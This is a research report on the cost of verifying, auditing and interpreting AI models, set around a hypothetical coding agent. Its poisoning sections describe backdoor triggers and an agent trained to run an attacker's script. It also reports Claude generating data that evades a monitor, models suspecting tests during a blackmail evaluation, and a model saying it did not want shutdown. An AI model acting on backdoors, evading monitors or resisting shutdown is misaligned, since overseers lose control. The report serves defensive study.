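**y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)**

Each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 1, so simple bound propagation concludes that y is at most 2. But y never exceeds 1, because the two units can't both be active. The bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5. Splitting the problem at x = 0 proves the tighter bound of 1, because one unit is always zero in each half.

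The best modern tools combine the two ideas. They quickly calculate bounds that track how values depend on the input, and split into cases only where the bounds are too loose. More splitting makes the bounds tighter but the calculation longer. Loose bounds are a serious problem in deep networks because each layer starts from the loose ranges of the layer before.

### What verification tools can handle now

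Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* on 13 tools that competed to prove or refute properties of neural networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 properties and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A tool that researchers built in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code came second, solving 3,108. Problems on the aircraft networks from 2017, some of which originally took days to solve, are now routine, with a time limit of about two minutes each.

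The organisers and participants choose problems that tools have some hope of solving, so a 94% success rate is weak evidence of how the tools would do on networks in general. The largest network had 138 million parameters, but only 18 problems involved it, and some of those let just one pixel vary. How many inputs may vary, and by how much, can affect a problem's difficulty more than the number of parameters does.

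Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder. The competition's benchmark of image-recognising transformers used networks with 68,000 to 76,000 parameters and two or three layers, and allowed each colour value to change by at most 1 part in 255. The large version of the coding agent is over a million times bigger. The benchmark's creators first searched each image for easy counterexamples, taking 100 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, and removed the images that had them. At $40 a step, the same search on a single session of the coding agent would cost $4 million.

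Making a network larger can also make it harder to prove anything about it. One problem set used image classifiers trained specifically to be provable. On one set of images, widening the network raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.5% to 85.4%, but the share of images on which α,β-CROWN could prove the answer correct and stable fell from 66% to 60%. The share on which it reached the time limit of 1,000 seconds per image more than doubled, to 14%.

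Verification software has bugs too. The competition's organisers counted 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. They want tools to eventually produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, a tool's result is strong evidence, but a bug in the tool could make it wrong.

### Certifying one input with random noise

Randomised smoothing classifies many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, and returns the most common answer, without analysing the network's structure. If that answer wins by a large margin, a small change to the input can't overturn it, because the noisy copies of the changed input would mostly overlap with those of the original.

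Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove a tight version of this guarantee. If the winning answer has probability p and the noise has standard deviation σ, no change smaller than

**R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)**

can alter the answer. Here R is measured as straight-line distance across all the pixels, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left.

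The tester has to estimate p from samples, typically about 100,000 for each input. If all 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9% confidence, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, and R is 3.8σ. Ten times as many samples would extend R by only about 14%. More noise extends R further but makes the images harder to recognise.

This method scales much better than exact verification because it only has to run the network. If a network takes 100 times as much compute to run, it takes 100 times as much to certify. Cohen and colleagues used the method on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and obtained a classifier that was provably correct on 49% of images for all changes smaller than 0.5. Changing one colour value in one pixel by half its range is a change of about that size.

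*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) explains that the guarantee is probabilistic and applies only around a particular point. The guarantee also covers the smoothed classifier, not the original network, so the developer would have to deploy the noisy version. For the coding agent, 100,000 noisy copies of one session would cost $1 million, and there is no obvious way to take a vote among 100,000 different programs.

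### Proofs about transformers

Attention multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, so a transformer doesn't break down into linear pieces as a ReLU network does. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) track these products more exactly than earlier methods and verify outputs of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. Their guarantees hold for small changes to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token. These changes are typically only 3% to 7% of the distance from a token to its nearest neighbour, so the guarantees don't cover replacing even one word.

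On a version with 355 million parameters, each sample took about 45 minutes. The method certified 41% of cases, while a search found no counterexample in 91%. Nobody knows which of the uncertified cases without a known counterexample are safe. The results for the whole network also rely on an error estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor, so they are not complete mathematical proofs.

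Compact proofs are short because they use an understanding of how the model works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They prove that a model's average accuracy over all possible inputs is at least b. The simplest proof runs the model on all 64⁴ inputs, about 17 million. This gives the exact accuracy, but each additional number would multiply the inputs by 64, and four was the most they could feasibly check.

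They then examined the models and found that each attends most to the largest number and copies it. Knowing this, they can check the parts of the model separately in a proof, and assume the worst case for anything left unexplained.

| Proof | Computation (FLOPs) | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check each part separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use how each part works | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

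The second proof takes about 4 million times less computation than the first and loses less than 5 percentage points. The third cuts computation by another factor of 16 but proves much less, even though the models are just as accurate. Gross and colleagues identify the main obstacle as small unexplained errors in different parts of the model. These mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for all of them adding up in the most harmful way, so the bound for a deep model could easily be worthless.

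People also had to write these proofs by hand, which *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) calls the main bottleneck for larger models. That may change quickly, because an AI-written verifier has just come second in an international competition. But writing proofs faster wouldn't by itself stop the errors from adding up. As of August 2026, *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) still describes such proofs as limited to small models.

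Attempts at larger scale have had to make weaker claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) verifies one behaviour, closing quotation marks, in a specially constructed version of a GPT-2-scale model. The result covers only a declared set of prompts, and the researchers found a counterexample outside that set. *BlockCert* (2025) produces certificates for separate blocks of a model with 1.1 billion parameters. It includes a computer-checked theorem about how errors combine across blocks, but the errors are measured on test prompts, and the theorem needs an assumption about how much each block can amplify them. The paper explicitly disclaims any guarantee for all inputs.

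### Which claims a proof can be about

A formal claim about a language model needs a precise set of inputs, or a precise distribution over them, and a condition on the output that a program can check. Some useful claims fit this form, such as that a model never outputs a particular password given any prompt of up to 1,000 tokens, that its output is always valid code in some language, or that it answers at least 95% of a fixed list of questions correctly. Such a claim may still be infeasible to prove, since there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens.

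Claims can also be about probability, such as that a model produces a forbidden phrase in fewer than one in a million replies to prompts drawn from a stated distribution. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that research on verifying transformers has mostly focused on small changes to the input, and that adapting methods for rare events to language models remains an open challenge.

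Similarity in meaning is harder to express mathematically. One set of problems in the verification competition uses a tiny classifier that recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. Its creators wrote several rewordings of each question, used a language model to convert each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew a box around the resulting points. A tool can prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. But a new rewording may fall outside the box, and the proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers.

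"Harmful" and "deceptive" have no agreed mathematical definition. A developer can use a judge model's verdict instead, but a proof would then show only that the judge never classifies an output as harmful or deceptive. The claim about the coding agent has the same problem. A program can check whether a file has disappeared, but whether the user gave permission may depend on how a reasonable person would read an ambiguous message.

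The developer can avoid some of this by proving something about the scaffold instead. Suppose the scaffold passes on a delete command only after the user clicks a button to confirm it. That is a property of ordinary software, so a proof of it holds whatever the model's size. But the proof must cover every way the agent could erase the user's data. If the agent can overwrite a file with an empty one, it can erase data without a delete command.

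## Checking the training data

A backdoor is a hidden rule that a model learned from its training data, such as writing gibberish after a certain trigger phrase. The searches in the previous section can easily miss one. If the model behaves normally until the whole trigger appears, inputs with part of the trigger score no higher than any others, so the scores can't guide the search. But the developer can still look in the training data for the documents from which the model learned the rule. Developers also check training data for private information, dangerous knowledge, and the source of unwanted behavior they have already noticed.

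The large version of the coding agent trained on 15 trillion tokens. If documents average 1,000 tokens, that is 15 billion documents.

### What each method costs

A scorer with s parameters takes 2sD FLOPs to read D tokens, while training a model with N parameters on them takes 6ND. The dataset size cancels out:

**cost of one scoring pass / cost of training = s / 3N**

Running a scorer as large as the model takes a third as much compute as training the model, whatever the model's size. Running a scorer with 1 billion parameters takes a third as much compute as training the small version of the coding agent, which is the same size, but only 0.33% as much as training the large version.

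The table compares this method with others, using the price per FLOP from earlier sections. At that price, training the large version costs $450 million and training the small one costs $6,000.

| Method | Cost relative to training, small version | Cost relative to training, large version | Price, large version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass with a 1-billion-parameter scorer | 33% | 0.33% | $1.5 million |
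| Comparing every pair of documents | 0.33% | 2.5% | $11 million |
| One pass with a scorer as large as the model | 33% | 33% | $150 million |
| Calculating a gradient for every document | 100% | 100% | $450 million |
| Training 128 comparison models | 128 times | 128 times | $58 billion |
| Retraining without each document in turn | 20 million times | 15 billion times | $7 × 10¹⁸ |
| Exact Data Shapley (explained below) | a number with 6 million digits | a number with 4.5 billion digits | |

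The second row assumes that each document has already been reduced to a list of 1,000 numbers, so comparing two lists takes about 2,000 FLOPs. The row's relative compute rises with the number of training tokens per parameter, which goes from 20 in the small version to 150 in the large one. It would stay the same if the model and dataset grew by the same factor.

So a small scorer becomes relatively cheaper as the model grows, even though the cost of one pass rises from $2,000 to $1.5 million. Most of this advantage disappears if the developer needs a larger, more capable scorer to recognise subtler problems.

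Rescoring the full dataset after each of ten revisions to the scorer costs $15 million. A developer can instead test the revisions on a random sample of a million documents, which costs $100 a pass, and score the full dataset once at the end. The sample is large enough for tuning a filter that removes one document in 20, but it probably contains no example of a problem that affects only a few hundred documents in the full dataset.

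### Filtering before training

The best-documented filter of this kind comes from O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*. They wanted a model that lacked knowledge related to biological weapons, so that nobody could bring that knowledge out by fine-tuning it. Their filter has two stages:

1. A program searches every document for words on a blocklist. About 92% of the documents contain fewer than two of these words, and the filter keeps them without further checks.
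2. A small classifier reads the rest, and the filter removes those whose estimated probability of containing unwanted knowledge is above a threshold.

Filtering took 2.62 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, or 0.83% of the 3.14 × 10²² FLOPs used to train a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The training figure is higher than the 6ND estimate (six FLOPs per parameter per token), mostly because the software repeated some calculations to save memory. Filtering would be about 1.2% of the 6ND estimate. The filtering figure excludes the keyword search because it runs on CPUs and takes very little computation.

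Building the filter accounted for about 70% of its cost, mostly from using a 70-billion-parameter model to write and label examples for the classifier. That work doesn't have to grow with the dataset. Running the classifier took only 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, because it processed about one document in twelve. Processing every document would have taken roughly 3% of training compute. If the same filter worked equally well on the coding agent's 15 trillion tokens, it would cost about $114,000, or 0.025% of the cost of training.

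To see whether the filter worked, O'Brien and colleagues trained models from scratch with and without it, then tested them on harmless biology knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind. When the models had to rate each of four answers separately, the unfiltered model chose the right one 36% of the time and the filtered models 24% to 27%, about the rate expected from guessing. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, the filtered models still scored 34% to 37%, compared with 43% for the unfiltered model, possibly because they could rule out some answers without knowing the subject. Filtering hardly changed the average score on general tests. The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood.

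The filtered models could still use the missing information when somebody put it in the prompt. This limits the claims that filtering can support about an agent with web access, which may find the information online. Showing that the model doesn't know something is much weaker than showing that the agent can't help with it.

The threshold matters too. The filter removed 5% of the documents in the final stage of training at a threshold of about 0.01, and 2% at 0.5. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their filter used less than 1% of the compute of a training run, but measuring its effect took whole training runs. The developer of the coding agent is unlikely to spend $450 million training an unfiltered copy of the large version for comparison, so the evidence would have to come from smaller models. A later section discusses when such results carry over.

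Filters seem to work less well on traits than on facts. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied three traits that a version of Google's Gemini had picked up during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example replies, often written by another model (the teacher). The traits were negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a contrived test. For the last two, they found small sets of prompts where replacing the teacher's replies with another model's removed the trait, but deleting the prompts altogether did not. One possible explanation is that the teacher's remaining replies were enough to pass the trait on, and only examples of different behaviour could counteract them. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data carry the traits, so nobody can yet write a filter for those features.

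### Tracing a behaviour back to documents

Data attribution starts from the other end. Suppose the coding agent has begun to delete log files without asking, and the developer wants to know which training documents taught it to. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without a suspect document and see what changes. Influence functions, a technique from 1970s statistics, estimate the result without retraining:

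**influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L**

The calculation has four steps:

1. Express the behaviour as a number f, such as the log-probability that the agent issues a particular delete command, and calculate its gradient ∇f, which lists how f would change with each parameter.
2. Multiply ∇f by the inverse of the Hessian, H, a table of how sharply the training error curves as the parameters change. This accounts for how strongly the rest of the data holds each combination of parameters in place.
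3. For each training document, calculate ∇L, the gradient of the model's error on that document.
4. Multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the results and reverse the sign. A positive total means that more training on the document would make the behaviour more likely.

A model with one parameter shows how this works. Suppose the parameter is the average of nine values, equal to 10, and we want to estimate how adding a tenth value of 20 would change it. If the error on each value is half the squared distance from the parameter, H is 1, ∇f is 1 and ∇L is 10 − 20 = −10. The influence is 10, which we divide by the nine existing values to get an estimated rise of 1.1. The average actually rises by 1, and the gap between the estimate and the true change shrinks as the dataset grows. A neural network is much less predictable, because a change in the data can make training follow a different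 path.

Steps 2 and 3 take the most computation. The Hessian of the large version has 10²² entries, too many to write down, let alone invert. The traditional workaround is a procedure of up to thousands of iterations, each requiring about as much computation as a gradient. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, replaced this procedure with an approximation that breaks the Hessian into blocks and describes each with much smaller tables. The approximation was about as accurate and orders of magnitude faster. They used it on language models with up to 52 billion parameters, whereas the largest earlier application was to image models with 300 million.

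Step 3 takes a forward and a backward pass over every document, which is the same computation as training. Grosse and colleagues reduced the cost by calculating each document's gradient once and using it for dozens of questions. For 50 questions about the large version, this would lower the cost per question from $450 million to $9 million. They also used a keyword method to pick out promising documents first. Calculating gradients for only the 10,000 most promising documents would cost the developer about $300.

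A keyword search is most likely to miss influential documents when the model is large, which is also when this shortcut is necessary. Grosse and colleagues, for example, studied why an AI assistant said it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages merely shared words with the reply, such as "continue" and "existing". For a model with 52 billion parameters, the top passages had few words in common with the reply, and the most influential was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew.

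The developer could also compress and store every gradient. A random projection, which is a standard way to shorten lists of numbers while roughly preserving the products in step 4, could reduce each gradient to 4,000 numbers. All 15 billion gradients would then fit in about 120 terabytes, and the developer could answer later questions without another pass over the data. But the first pass would still take as much compute as training, and the stored gradients would come from a single checkpoint.

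The answers may be wrong. Grosse and colleagues searched only a fraction of the training data, so they probably missed passages more influential than the ones they found. They left out the attention layers and all fine-tuning. They also acknowledge that influence functions are poor at predicting the effect of actually retraining a neural network, and that they checked their estimates against a narrower quantity that describes small changes around the finished model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested the method on several tasks and found that it did badly in most settings. They blame errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, fine-tuning that may not have settled at a stable point, and a flaw in the idea itself, since changes in a model's parameters need not correspond to changes in its behaviour.

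The size of the models doesn't settle this disagreement, because running the calculation on a model with 52 billion parameters is no evidence that it finds the true causes. A list of influential documents is a good way to identify possible causes. The developer could remove those documents, repeat part of the training and see whether the agent still deletes log files. Without such a test, the list is weak evidence about where the behavior came from and no evidence that the remaining documents are harmless.

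### Retraining many times

Answering some questions about data seems to require many new models. One example is membership inference, which means determining whether a particular document was in a model's training data. The developer can look this up, but an outsider who could work it out from the model alone might learn, for example, that somebody's medical record was in the dataset. Testers run the attack themselves to measure how much an outsider could learn.

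*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) tested one of the strongest known attacks. The attacker collects a pool of documents twice as large as the training set and trains reference models, each on a random half of the pool, so that about half the models are trained on any given document. The attacker then measures how well each reference model predicts the document, and checks whether the target model predicts it more like the models that were trained on it or more like those that weren't.

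Hayes and colleagues trained over 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters and used 128 for each attack. They measured success by the AUC, the chance that a document from the training data scores higher than one from outside it, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing.

| Parameters in the target model | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
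| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1 billion | 0.553 |

These models saw each document once, as is common in large training runs. The attack always did slightly better than guessing, but the results follow no clear trend that the developer could extend to 100 billion parameters. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would not have helped much. Repeating documents made the attack more effective. When a model with 44 million parameters saw half as many documents twice each, the AUC rose from 0.620 to 0.744.

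The largest of these models is almost exactly the size of the coding agent's small version. For that version, 128 reference models would cost about $770,000, and for the large version they would cost $58 billion. Attacks that need no reference models are cheaper but often do no better than guessing, so an auditor who tries only one of these and finds nothing has learned very little about privacy. Some studies reported an AUC of about 0.8 for such attacks, but they compared documents from before and after the end of a model's training data, so the attacks could succeed just by distinguishing older documents from newer ones.

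The strong attack's modest results are averages, and an average near 0.5 can hide a few documents that are easy to identify. Hayes and colleagues found that documents seen late in training tended to be at greater risk. They also found no correlation between this attack and extraction, in which an attacker gets the model to reproduce its training data, so a good result on one does not remove the need to test the other.

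Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou introduced in 2019, needs far more retraining. It measures a document's value as the average change in the model's performance when the document is added to the training data, taken over every order in which the documents could be added. Averaging over every order accounts for documents that can stand in for one another. If documents A and B teach the same fact, removing either one changes nothing, so a tester who removes one at a time would give both a value of zero. In each order, Data Shapley credits whichever of the two is added first, so on average each gets half the credit.

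To calculate this exactly, the developer must know how a model trained on each possible subset of the data would perform. A set of n documents has 2ⁿ subsets, so even 20 documents would require about a million training runs. Treating each whole source, such as all of the encyclopedias, as a single item makes the number manageable. Ten sources have 1,024 subsets, which contain half of the data on average, so training on all of the subsets costs 512 times as much as training once on the full dataset. That comes to about $3 million for the small version and $230 billion for the large one.

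### 250 documents among 15 billion

Much of the research on poisoned training data assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of it, which for a large model would mean planting an implausible number of documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and datasets of up to 260 billion tokens. They planted documents containing ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish, and checked whether the finished models wrote gibberish after the trigger.

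The backdoor failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every model size with 250, although those documents were 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest one's. Souly and colleagues suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which makes up for the extra clean data. They got similar results with a backdoor that switches the model's language, and when fine-tuning a model with 8 billion parameters to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the language backdoor.

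If the pattern holds up to the large version of the coding agent, an attacker needs to supply one document in 60 million. The chance that a random audit of a share q of the documents includes at least one of the 250 is

**1 − (1 − q)²⁵⁰**

This reaches 95% when q is about 1.2%, or 3/250, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. The required share is the same for any dataset, so larger datasets take more work to check even though the attack stays the same size.

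| | Small version | Large version |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the dataset | 20 million | 15 billion |
| Documents to read | 240,000 | 180 million |
| Reading time for people | 12,000 hours | 9 million hours |

The last row uses the earlier assumption of three minutes per 1,000 tokens. Nine million hours is about 4,500 years of full-time work. The large version itself could read the 180 million documents for $1.8 million, but a 1-billion-parameter scorer could read all 15 billion for less. If the small scorer can detect the poison, the full pass is better value because it could find all 250 poisoned documents rather than just one.

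Whether the pass is useful then depends on its false alarm rate. A scorer that wrongly flags one clean document in 1,000 would flag 15 million, or 60,000 for every poisoned one. At one in a million, it would flag 15,000, which people could read in 750 hours. A scorer might achieve that rate when looking for gibberish, which is easy to spot, but a competent attacker would choose something less conspicuous.

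凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a case similar to the coding agent's. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and Anthropic trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch and turned them into command-line agents. They hid malicious instructions in normal-looking documents, such as the notes programmers attach to code changes. When a file path contained a certain word, the agent was supposed to write a command that runs a script from the attacker's server.

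The poison made up 0.1% of the training text, and the backdoor survived fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on clean data. The agent built on the largest model wrote the attacker's command for 92.7% of the test prompts and never did so on ordinary requests. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the command, so a single attempt could succeed as little as 8% of the time. Even that rate would be disastrous for a product with 10 million sessions a day if the trigger were a common word.

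If 0.1% of documents are poisoned, a random sample of 3,000 would contain at least one poisoned document with 95% probability, however large the dataset. The auditor still needs a way to recognise it among thousands of ordinary programmers' notes.

It is also unclear when an attack depends on the number of poisoned documents and when on their share. *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning*, a forum post on a different fine-tuning attack, reports that success depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, with 2,000 among 3,000 clean ones working as well as 4,000 among 6,000. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* compared 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that the larger ones learned harmful behaviour more readily from small amounts of poisoned data. These results come from different attacks at different stages of training, so they may all be correct.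 But none supports the idea that a big enough dataset makes poisoned data harmless by diluting it.

### Harmful data that looks harmless

A screen that catches ordinary bad data may fail against data written to get past it. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a Claude model write training data intended to make a small research model misbehave broadly while passing a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly with fiction and role-play.

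This is the optimisation loop from the previous section, with training data in place of prompts. The result shows that a monitor's detection rate on known bad examples is a poor guide to how well it detects examples that somebody has optimised against it. It doesn't measure how often such data gets through in practice, because the attacker in the game could practise against the monitor, and screening is only one of several defences that Anthropic uses. The developer can use the same loop to improve the monitor by adding each successful attack to its training data and running the game again.

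A dataset can also pass a test of its effects and still change a model's behaviour once it is mixed with other data. A company might fine-tune a model on a dataset it has bought, find no change in behaviour and add the dataset to its training mix. In the main experiment of *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a teacher model to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second model fine-tuned on 5,000 of them never answered in German. When they instead mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 ordinary ones written for other users, the fine-tuned model answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

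Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that the name always appears with the number task in the poisoned data, so the model can learn to link the odd behaviour to the task rather than the name. The ordinary lists show the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the name as the explanation. When general instruction data replaced the ordinary lists, the model produced no German, so the clean data has to resemble the poisoned data.

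The effect extends beyond hidden signals and harmless quirks. Clarke and colleagues also used examples of a model gaming its tests, each with an instruction to do so. A model trained only on these examples gave misaligned answers to 6.7% of unrelated questions when the instruction was present, close to the 4.3% it gave before training. When these examples made up only 20% of the data and the rest were ordinary answers, the figure rose to 15.7%. Without the instruction it stayed at about 4.5%, so a routine test would have missed the change.

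Attribution methods don't handle this neatly either. In the German experiment, neither the poisoned lists nor the ordinary ones had any effect alone, but together they produced a 72% effect. Data Shapley would split this equally, assigning 36 points to the ordinary lists. Although this split fairly describes what caused the behaviour, it is a poor guide to which supplier to blame.

The experiments used small models and data the researchers built for the purpose, and nobody has tested the effect in pretraining. If it does occur there, the developer would have to test combinations of sources, and ten sources form 45 pairs and 1,023 combinations in all. Trying them on a small model would be affordable, but models differ in what they learn. Qwen3-8B answered in German at most 4% of the time after training on 100,000 poisoned lists and no ordinary ones, while Gemma 3 4B reached 74% after training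 on the same number.

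## Inspecting the model's internals

A clean test record and a screened training set are indirect evidence about what a model has learned. Interpretability researchers look for more direct evidence in the model's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates for every token. In the large version of the coding agent, each of the 80 layers produces 10,240 activations per token.

Inspecting a model's activations could help when failures are too rare to find by testing. If an agent completes a hundred thousand sessions without losing data, the results don't show whether it never considered deleting a file or nearly deleted one a thousand times, but its activations might. They might also show that the agent recognised that it was being tested.

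*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) used a tool that translates activations into text to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In 10 of 16 evaluations, the tool found such signs in more than 5% of transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a suspicion. The tool flagged only 2 of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

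In one test, the model has a chance to blackmail an engineer who is about to replace it. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined and never mentioned a test in its written reasoning, but a tool's description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Someone who read only the output would have counted this as evidence of good behaviour in real use.

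Models' written reasoning may also be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that uses a layer's activations as its input. The simplest kind calculates

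**score = w · x + b**

where x is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length and b is a constant. To build a probe for unauthorised deletions, the developer collects examples of authorised and unauthorised ones, runs the model on them and chooses w and b so that the scores separate the two groups.

The calculation takes about 20,000 FLOPs per token, a ten-millionth of what the large version uses to process the same token. Probing one layer throughout a $10 session would therefore add about a ten-thousandth of a cent. *Monitoring concepts*, a review of related research, describes using such low-compute classifiers to monitor systems in use. A later section covers this kind of monitoring.

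The labelled examples cost far more. Running the model on 1,000 excerpts of 10,000 tokens each costs $100, but people would need 500 hours to label them at the pace assumed earlier. If the agent almost never destroys data without permission, the developer also has to stage the bad examples, and the probe may learn to detect the staging instead. The probe also covers only the behaviour the developer chose to look for, so a probe for deletions would miss that the agent is about to email a customer's files to a stranger.

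Probes for beliefs are harder to check because nobody can look up what a model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested their own tool by changing what the model had reason to believe. When they rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic, the suspicion their tool measured fell or stayed the same in every one, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise. The developer could check a probe in the same way.

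### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without labelled examples. It turns a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers called features, nearly all of which are zero for any given token, in three steps:

1. An encoder multiplies the activations x by a large table of weights and sets every result below a threshold to zero. The numbers left over are the active features.
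2. A decoder multiplies the features by another table to produce x̂, an approximation of the original activations.
3. Training adjusts both tables to reduce **‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active features)**, where λ sets the penalty for each active feature.

The 10,240 activations might become a million features, with about 100 active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one recognisable concept, such as online fraud.

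Sparse autoencoders grew quickly. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations for 40 billion tokens, and Anthropic extracted features from Claude 3 Sonnet the same year. Google's Gemma Scope, also from 2024, covered every layer of two smaller open models with more than 400 autoencoders and over 30 million features, many of them probably duplicates. Google DeepMind (2024) estimated that it used about 15% as much compute as training Gemma 2 9B, and that the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes. Its successor, described in Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers five models with up to 27 billion parameters and required about 110 petabytes of storage and training over 1 trillion parameters in total.

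The cost for another model is easy to estimate. An autoencoder with M features and n activations has 2nM parameters, so training it on T tokens takes about 12nMT FLOPs. A transformer with L layers of width n typically has about 12Ln² parameters, so training it on D tokens takes about 72Ln²D. With one autoencoder per layer, the number of layers cancels out:

**cost of the autoencoders / cost of training the model = MT / 6nD**

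For the large version, training autoencoders with a million features per layer on 8 billion tokens would take 0.9% as much computation as training the model did, and would cost $3.9 million. For the small version, if its layers are 2,048 wide, the same autoencoders would take about 33 times as much computation as training the model did. So autoencoders take less computation relative to training as models grow, unless larger models need many more features, which they may well do. Gao and colleagues argue that autoencoders have to be very large because language models learn so many concepts. With the number of features and tokens they used for GPT-4, covering all 80 layers of the large version would cost about $310 million, though software that skips inactive features could lower this.

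The approximation x̂ also loses information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimates that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's approximation typically made a model predict text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Newer autoencoders may do better, but researchers still don't agree on how to measure the quality of an autoencoder or its features (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025, *Gemma Scope 2*).

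### Labels, checks and new models

A trained autoencoder provides a million features identified only by number. McDougall and colleagues used a language model to label each feature and check the label. The model first reads some excerpts in which the feature is active and some in which it isn't, and writes a label explaining the feature. It then receives the label with a shuffled set of excerpts and predicts which ones activate the feature. These predictions should be more accurate when the label is good.

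The table estimates the total cost for the large version, assuming 2,000 tokens to label each feature and another 2,000 to check the label. It leaves out storage, which would be about 13 petabytes if the developer saved every activation from all 80 layers.

| Step | One layer | All 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Running the model on 8 billion tokens | $80,000 | $80,000 |
| Training the autoencoders | $49,000 | $3.9 million |
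| Labelling the features | $20,000 | $1.6 million |
| Checking the labels | $20,000 | $1.6 million |
| Total | $169,000 | $7.2 million |

Labelling all 80 million features by hand would take 13 million hours at ten minutes each, so the job is only feasible with automatic labelling. But the check only shows that a label predicts when a feature is active in text like the excerpts. To find out whether the feature affects what the agent does, the developer has to change the feature's value and see whether the agent's behaviour changes.

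Researchers must repeat every step for a model trained from scratch, because its activations encode information differently. A fine-tuned version of the same model takes less work. McDougall and colleagues built the autoencoders for Google's chat models by briefly training the ones they already had for the base models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their tool transfer well between fine-tuned versions of a model, although they didn't study this carefully.

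If the developer updates the agent every month, checking every label after each update would cost $19 million a year. Checking a random 10,000 labels costs only $200 and lets the developer estimate how many still hold, but it can't identify which of the other labels have changed. Probes are the cheapest to renew because the developer can reuse the labelled excerpts, running the new model on them for $100 and fitting the weights again.

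### Circuit tracing

Circuit tracing follows a single computation through the model to find out which parts produced a particular output. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ran an early test on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. They studied how the model, once it has worked out the answer to a multiple-choice question, picks the matching letter. Chinchilla got 68% of the letters right. They couldn't have studied this in the 7-billion-parameter version, which got only 26% right, about what guessing would achieve.

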